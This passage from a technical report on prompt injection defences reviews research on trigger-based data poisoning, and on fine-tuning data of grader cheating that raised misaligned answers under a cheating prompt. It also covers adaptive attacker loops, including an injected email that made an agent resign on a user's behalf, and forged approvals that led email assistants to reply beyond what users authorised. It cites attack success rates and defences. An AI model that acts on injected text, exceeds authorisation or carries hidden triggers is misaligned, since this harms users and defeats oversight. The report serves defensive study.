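To explain this, Clarke and colleagues propose that a model can link German with either the name or the task of continuing numbers. When every list comes with the name, training favours the task, so the effect disappears in ordinary conversation. Clean lists with other names rule out the task and leave Michael as the explanation. Their simple regression model predicts the strength of the hidden behaviour as

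$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+qn_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour with the task and the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises $L$ to about 0.76. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but it wrongly predicts that poisoned data alone would have little effect, however much there was. A Gemma model learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

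The effect also occurred with openly bad examples. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on replies that cheated a grading test, with a system prompt that explicitly asked for cheating. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at 4.5%. When they used general instruction data instead of the matching honest answers, the rate under the cheating prompt was 9.7%, and with school mathematics it was 6.0%. They also found the effect in a small image classifier.

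The data mixes that teach caution rely on clean examples that closely resemble attacks. The contrast can help a model learn the right distinction, but it can also tie the caution to the wrong feature. If every cautious example used one company's document template and every clean example used another, the model might be cautious only when it saw the first template. It would then pass any test that used that template. Nobody has tested this with injection training, but the same explanation would apply.

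Later data could bring overtrust back in the same way. A developer might buy a few hundred agent runs from a supplier whose agent obeyed every tool result. The runs might seem harmless when the developer tests them alone, but could teach the model to trust that supplier's format once mixed with good runs. About 500 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 clean ones were enough to produce the German behaviour. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before combining datasets, but they have not tested this. Their language experiments used small models and deliberately poisoned data, so an accidental effect may be much weaker.

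### Maintaining deployed agents

Companies that run agents keep training them against new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for its browser agent. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before submitting it. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent on attacks the current one fails to resist. It also improves the monitoring and other safeguards around the agent.

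In one attack found this way, an email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. In December 2025, OpenAI released an updated agent trained on newly discovered attacks. The company did not give attack success rates for either version or say whether the new one still resisted every older attack. The process is good evidence that caution needs maintenance, but it does not show how long each update lasts.

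Anthropic has published rates for its browser extension. In its test, an attacker combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each simulated environment. The rates below are shares of individual attacks. The models tested are no longer the company's newest.

| Model | No extra safeguards (%) | Earlier safeguards (%) | Improved safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
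| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to teach Claude to resist prompt injections, but the safeguards around the model account for most of the improvement in this table. Without safeguards, the rate of successful injections was the same for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The improved safeguards cut every model's rate by at least 80%. They include classifiers that scan untrusted content and interventions that guide the model after a warning.

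Even a 1.4% success rate can matter when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts succeeded independently, 100 of them would have about a 76% chance of producing at least one success. The real figure could be much lower if most successes came from a few vulnerable environments. Anthropic describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

Some protections outside the model can be more reliable for a narrow task. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) let an attacker revise its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect its secrets eventually failed, but a program that checked replies before the user received them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Searching a reply for a known secret is much easier than deciding whether an unusual bank transfer is legitimate.

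### Whether injection can ever be ruled out

Several papers from 2026 argue, under different assumptions, that perfect protection is impossible. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models that process instructions and data in the same internal space can't prevent every attack if nothing enforces a separation between the two. The proof doesn't rule out a very low attack success rate, or a system that enforces the separation outside the model.

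*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. It assumes that similar prompts get similar rewrites and that safe prompts are left unchanged. On a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave unchanged a prompt at the boundary, which counts as unsafe. The proof doesn't cover retraining the model or filters that reject doubtful prompts, and the boundary prompt may be only just unsafe, so the result is a poor guide to how much harm a deployed agent will do.

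*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* bears most directly on caution. Suppose an email says that a department head has approved a refund. An agent that can't check this receives the same evidence whether the approval is real or forged, so it must pay with the same probability $p$ in both cases. It therefore falls for the forgery with probability $p$ and rejects the real approval with probability $1-p$, and training can't reduce both errors at once.

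The argument is sound, but it applies only when the agent can't distinguish the two cases. A signed approval, a call to the department head or a lookup in company records could let it tell them apart. The paper acknowledges that its proof doesn't establish how often indistinguishable cases occur. When they do, a developer can still weigh the costs of the two errors. If 1% of such approvals are forged, paying without a check makes sense only if a fraudulent payment costs less than 99 times as much as a wrongly rejected one.

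The accompanying experiment shows how much an attacker can gain from forged evidence. An email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had permission to summarise messages, but the user had not asked it to reply to them. When given ordinary emails, it sent a reply in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. The researchers then let an attacker revise each email, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of them. Often the attacker invented an earlier message in which the user had approved the reply. The successful emails, unchanged, also worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

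Training against obvious injections did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from exceeding what the user had authorised. When the user had authorised only reading, the original model replied to 54.0% of emails that claimed authority, while the SecAlign version, which had this training, replied to 88.2%. More information about what the user had authorised did help. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of out-of-scope requests, but only 7.0% when given a record of earlier legitimate requests. An explicit rule about contacting outsiders eliminated violations by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.2 still broke it in 12% of cases.

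These results support moving some decisions out of the model. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) gives each input a trust level based on its source, and ordinary program code allows or blocks actions according to those levels. An email can supply facts but can't raise its own trust level. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't authorise an action as long as the trust levels are assigned correctly and nobody has compromised the program.

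The proof doesn't cover what the model writes, so the system handles that with prompts that strip commands from untrusted text and mark its source. With an unmodified Gemma model, these prompts raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94% and lowered answer quality by about 4%. The model resisted 87% of adaptive attacks. Because the boundary is strict, the program won't act on a genuine approval in an email with a low trust level until a more trusted source confirms it. The system therefore avoids unauthorised actions but causes more interruptions, which is the same trade-off the impossibility argument describes.

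OpenAI also recommends that developers limit the damage an agent can do if an attack succeeds. ChatGPT's Safe Url feature, for example, detects when the assistant would send information from a conversation to a third party, then asks the user for approval or blocks the transfer. Training can reduce how often the agent needs these controls, but the evidence doesn't justify removing them.

### When to test again

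Retesting whenever the model, its data or its attackers change is safer than assuming that restored caution lasts for a fixed period, such as six months. The evidence doesn't support a fixed period.

| Event | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| Before further training | Save results for old attacks, wrong tool results, unsupported objections and harmless tasks |
| After any fine-tuning, even on harmless data | Repeat all of these tests |
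| After preference training or reinforcement learning | Add questions where the user is wrong and questions where the user has good evidence, and plot the log-odds after each round |
| After adding a new data source | Repeat the tests with that source's templates, names and system prompts |
| After training on a new attack | Test every older attack type as well as the new one |
| Before release, and when a stronger attacker model becomes available | Train or run a fresh adaptive attacker against the finished agent |

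The tests for harmless tasks should include instructions the agent needs to follow, such as a login notice. The tests of tool results should compare correct, wrong and missing input.

Detecting rare failures requires large tests. At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found with the coding prompt, a developer would need about 730 independent answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Without that prompt, the rate was ten times lower, so the developer would need about 7,300. Testing with cues from the training data therefore takes far fewer questions than testing with ordinary ones, but it works only if the developer has kept a record of those cues.

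A rise from 1% to 2.7% is easier to detect, since 1,000 cases should produce about 27 failures instead of 10. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would also help distinguish a lasting change from an unlucky run. If caution has fallen, the developer should retrain on old and new failures together and then rerun the tests for harmless tasks.
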